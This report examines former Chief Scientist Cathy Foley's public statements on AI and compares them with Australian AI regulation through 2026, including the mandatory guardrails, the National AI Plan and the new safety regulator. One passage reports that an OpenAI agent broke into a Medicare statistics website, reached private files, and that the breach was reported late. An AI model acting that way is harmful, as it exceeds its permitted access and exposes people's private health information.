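Foley returned briefly to AI in her last major address, the *Ralph Slatyer Address on Science and Society*, on 25 November 2024. She said Australia had to work out how to provide enough data centres, and the energy to run them, to meet demand from AI and high-performance computing. She said the shortage would "start to bite in just a couple of years". In March, she had told Q+A that energy supply would limit AI's growth. The National Science and Technology Council had started a project on research infrastructure, which she left to her successor.

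She also urged Australians to "back ourselves" instead of fearing the consequences of AI, robotics, automation and new forms of energy. Brookes, in *‘Step up and lead’*, reported the address as a call for patience from policymakers and a cultural leap of faith. In the address, Foley complained that Australia had too little tolerance for risk, citing caution about sharing data. Accepting more risk is good advice for a country deciding whether to fund a quantum computer, where the main danger is losing the money. With AI, the people who bear the risk often did not choose to take it, as she had recognised when she spoke about loan applicants in 2021.

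### Senate Estimates

The published summaries of Senate Estimates hearings list no question to Foley about AI. On 1 June 2023, the day the government released the generative AI report, senators discussed the staffing and independence of her office, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Key Issues*. For the June 2024 hearings, the committee's *Key issues* lists two topics under the program that included her office: the government's deal with the quantum computing company PsiQuantum and the state of Australian research funding. AI appears only under Geoscience Australia, in a discussion of how the technology is used in the resources sector. These summaries give main topics, so they could omit a passing remark.

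Senate estimates hearings were unlikely to reveal Foley's views on regulation. Under a Senate rule that the chair reads out at the start of hearings, senators may ask departmental officers to explain policy but not to give opinions on it. The rule appears in the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2024) for 7 November 2024, when the department's secretary referred to evidence Foley had given about the PsiQuantum assessment. In *Australia’s outgoing Chief Scientist Dr Cathy Foley*, Walsh, who chaired the committee, recalled Foley's last appearance before it. Walsh did not mention AI, but recalled Foley talking about solar technology that Australia had invented and others had manufactured, and calling the investment in quantum an "amazing opportunity".

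A pack by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) for the hearing of 15 February 2024 includes a brief titled "Safe and Responsible AI", which officials prepared for the program covering science, technology and commercialisation. Foley was on the witness list for that program, but so were the department's own technology officials, and nothing in the pack indicates that anyone wrote the brief for her. Another brief in the pack refers to her in the third person. The AI brief sets out government policy, including work on options for mandatory guardrails and $34.5 million for graduate programs in AI and emerging technologies. It is evidence of what the department was ready to tell senators, not of Foley's own statements or views.

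## How her positions compare with government policy

Foley rarely asked in public for more AI regulation than the government was already considering. When she gave her Melbourne oration in October 2021, Australia had no law specific to AI and relied on general laws, such as privacy and discrimination law. Scott Morrison's government had added two policy documents. The AI Ethics Framework of 2019 contained eight voluntary principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability. The AI Action Plan of June 2021 was mostly a spending program, worth about $124 million, for research, scholarships and a National AI Centre. Foley praised the plan and referred her audience to the framework.

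That May, the Australian Human Rights Commission had proposed a stronger measure, an AI Safety Commissioner. This independent office, set up by law, would provide technical expertise to existing regulators and advise government and business. Foley mentioned the proposal but did not endorse it. No government created the office, although the AI Safety Institute of 2026 does some of the same work within the industry department.

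When Foley spoke to the Kyoto meeting in October 2023, Ed Husic's department was already consulting on new rules. She pointed to its Safe and Responsible AI discussion paper but did not say what rules should follow. In January 2024 the government published an interim response to more than 500 submissions. It concluded that existing laws probably did not prevent enough harm, and that voluntary promises would not be enough for high-risk uses. It planned to leave low-risk uses largely alone.

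In September 2024 the government proposed the mandatory guardrails, ten legal duties for organisations that developed or used high-risk AI. These organisations would have to make someone responsible for compliance, manage risks, check their data, test and monitor their systems, and make sure a person could intervene. They would also have to tell people when AI was making decisions about them, let those people challenge the result, share information with other firms in the supply chain, and keep records. The tenth duty was a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation had met the other nine.

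Whether a system counted as high-risk would have depended mainly on its likely effects on people's rights, health or legal position. This test would probably have covered much hiring and lending software. The most capable general-purpose models would have counted as high-risk regardless of use. The government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard the same day, with the same first nine items, so that companies could start early. The standard replaced the conformity assessment with a call for companies to consult the people their systems affected.

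The proposal matched the principles Foley had named in 2021 and went further by turning them into duties. It also included a way for people to challenge a decision, which she had left out in Kyoto. Her use of the proposal's word "guardrails" does not show that she supported it, because she used the word for safeguards of any kind, legal or not, and called for them on Q+A six months before the proposal.

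### The return to existing law

The mandatory guardrails were still a proposal when Foley left office in December 2024. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged ministers to pause them until existing law had been checked for gaps. Ministers set them aside that December. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) states that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. Under the plan, ministers would amend particular laws where they found problems, issue voluntary guidance, and set up the AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. The institute replaced a planned advisory body whose job, AAP reported, would have included developing the guardrails.

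In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended a single law for high-risk AI across the whole economy. The Australian Government (2026) replied on 1 April 2026. It answered the recommendations in groups, by subject, without directly accepting or rejecting that one, and repeated its preference for existing law. It added that the new institute "will not be a regulator".

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, defended this position in *AI Safety Forum* in July 2026, arguing that it meant "not fewer rules" but "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". Australia's medicines regulator, for instance, already oversees AI in medical device software, and a new AI regulator would take years to learn as much about medicine. Consumer law likewise applies to faulty products whether or not they contain AI, and a Treasury review found that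 buyers of AI products already had the same protections as other buyers.

The critics' best reply is that most of these laws work only after harm has occurred, and only if somebody complains. A rejected borrower can't easily allege discrimination by a model she doesn't know exists. Professor Davis, an academic, said in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* that "a lot of the decision-making is invisible." The government had accepted much the same point in January 2024.

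Critics also doubted that regulators would get enough technical help. The institute began work in June 2026 with $29.8 million over four years. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) compares this with about $460 million for its British counterpart and $50 million over five years for Canada's. On these figures, Australia spends about three-quarters as much a year as Canada, but only a small fraction of what Britain spends.

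### The Medicare breach and a new regulator

The government partly changed course in the second half of 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests* on 15 July, Albanese (2026) promised mandatory "Australian Standards for AI", with legislation early in 2027, and set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate their design. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the shift "significant". But the rules he described were mostly about data centres, including their power and water, and artists' control of their work. Albanese did not want to legislate for every possible risk because he thought that might deter investment in Australia. SBS reported that Greens senator David Shoebridge complained the office would have no statutory powers, while Opposition Leader Angus Taylor expected "more bureaucracy".

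Then the government learned that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached private files. OpenAI reported the breach only in September, to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. This was awkward for ministers who had argued that existing law was a sound foundation.

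On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and six binding standards for companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage, deal with major risks, report incidents, allow independent assessment of their models, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules changed (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach (Xinhua, 2026, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*). One was to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. The legislation is still pending, so these duties are not yet binding.

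The new standards apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, whereas the 2024 guardrails would have applied to a bank that used a risky model to assess borrowers. The government still relies on existing law and piecemeal amendments for lending, hiring and most other everyday uses of AI, which were the uses Foley worried about most in 2021.

### Foley's concerns in current policy

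Government policy on audits now matches Foley's position and, for frontier models, goes further. The new standards would require companies to accept outside reviewers like those she suggested at Davos in 2023, and would penalise companies that refused. At least as So listed them, the standards do not specify who would choose the assessors or whether a bad result could stop a release. They also do not cover the simpler algorithms whose assumptions Foley wanted people to be able to examine.

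Accountability for individual decisions has advanced mainly inside government. The Attorney-General is developing rules for automated decisions by federal agencies, following a royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The scheme, which did not depend on AI, spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and treated the average as their actual earnings, the kind of approximation that Foley objected to in Melbourne. The new rules will not cover private lenders that make the same kind of mistake.

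Transparency rules are weaker than she wanted. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of important decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use. Customers may learn that their bank uses a model, but not why it turned them down. A 2022 review of the Act proposed a right to ask for meaningful information about such decisions. In April 2026 the Australian Government was still considering the proposal as part of its work on government services. Labels on AI-generated content remain voluntary for most businesses.

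Foley's position on privacy went further than the law, and still does. The 2022 review recommended a rule much like her principle about "I consent" boxes, requiring organisations to handle personal information fairly and reasonably even when people had consented. The government agreed in principle in 2023 but left the rule out of its 2024 amendments. In July 2026, *AI Consumer safety priorities* by Wells, Rishworth and colleagues listed consultation on a second round of privacy reform as a priority.

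Government policy largely doesn't address her concern about hiring. The government has not banned AI job interviews, and it has dropped the guardrails most likely to have covered recruitment software. In the National AI Plan, ministers said they were considering reforms to tackle algorithmic bias. They have since made workplace AI safety one of five priorities for a forum of employers, unions and government. Discrimination law still protects applicants, but they can use it only if they find out that software treated them unfairly.

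Foley described the danger of misinformation without proposing a law against it. The government went further and tried to regulate it, but mostly failed. In November 2024 it abandoned a bill that would have made online platforms manage misinformation, because the Senate would not pass it. Another bill would have banned misleading electoral advertising and required labels on material altered with AI, but did not pass before the 2025 election. The remaining measures are narrower. They include criminal offences for sexual deepfakes, a promised media literacy strategy, and a planned "digital duty of care" that would make technology companies responsible for preventing some online harms. An official taskforce found that AI had not interfered with the delivery of the 2025 election. The ADM+S Centre still listed misinformation and deceptive deepfakes among the risks needing government action in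 July 2026.

Ministers now talk about domestic expertise much as Foley did in 2022. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Charlton argued that Australia could "build this industry or rent it". The government's April 2026 response listed $47 million for graduate training in AI and other emerging technologies, and a million free places in a short online course. In the response, the government named computer vision, field robotics and AI evaluation among Australia's strengths, and saw an advantage in specialised products for health, farming and manufacturing. Foley's argument in October 2023 implied this kind of specialisation.

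In July, the ABC's Sarah Ferguson pointed out to Albanese that Canada was spending $2 billion on its own computing capacity. He replied that investment in Australia would be overwhelmingly private and that Australian rules would protect sovereignty (*Television interview*). Rules can control what a foreign company does in Australia, but they can't replace its models if it leaves. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reported that local companies and experts wanted the government to buy from Australian firms even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, wanted to attract more model training to Australia and argued that the regulator would be effective only if the country joined the frontier AI supply chain.

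### Tony Haymet, and Foley after 2024

Foley's successor, the oceanographer Tony Haymet, sounded more cheerful about AI at first. In January 2025 he called it "a great opportunity", partly because Australia could supply the renewable electricity that other countries wanted for it, Ikonomou reported in *Golden opportunity for Australia as AI charges ahead*. Foley had seen AI's demand for energy mainly as a problem. Haymet was also not worried about over-regulation, though the government was still considering the mandatory guardrails.

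By April 2026 Haymet sounded more like Foley. In a speech to the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, he recalled her 2021 video address and argued that strong ethical frameworks "do not slow innovation" and that they build public trust (Haymet, 2026). He also warned that AI would harm some groups more than others, naming regional Australians, First Nations communities, people with disability and workers in badly affected industries. The two differed in emphasis on foreign rules. Foley had wanted countries to align their rules, while Haymet praised the centre for helping Australia join the global debate "rather than importing rules written elsewhere". He described the National AI Plan as the government's framework and did not mention the guardrails it had displaced four months earlier.

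Foley became president of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering in January 2026 for a three-year term. In the Royal Society of New South Wales' *Distinguished Fellow, Cathy Foley, elected as the next ATSE President*, she recalled seeing "firsthand" how evidence-based advice had helped while she was Chief Scientist. She was commenting on scientific advice in general, not on the decision to drop the guardrails. She also sits on the board of CSIRO, which is working with the AI Safety Institute on how people can oversee capable AI systems. Her roles at the academy and CSIRO do not mean that their statements on AI are hers.

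### The question of influence

By 2026 ministers were making many of the arguments Foley had made. Albanese, like Foley in 2021, cited social media as a warning. He asked his audience to imagine that the world had set limits a decade earlier. In November he called social licence "absolutely critical". Charlton told the AFR summit that trust was "the foundation" of an AI industry.

None of this shows that they got the ideas from her. Charlton supported his argument with an international survey and the American backlash against data centres. The Ethics Framework already contained most of her principles before she became Chief Scientist, so she may have been following policy in 2021. The main changes since then have simpler explanations, including the arrival of ChatGPT, the Productivity Commission's advice and the Medicare breach.

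She may still have influenced policy in private. The *Workplan* of Australia's Chief Scientist lists advice on critical technologies, a category that included AI, among her main tasks, and her unpublished advice could include a strong argument for or against the mandatory guardrails. Her public restraint is weak evidence of what she advised, because a serving adviser has reasons not to criticise ministers openly, and for much of 2023 and 2024 the government was still deciding its policy. Husic's department prepared the guardrails proposal, and any part she played in it was not public.
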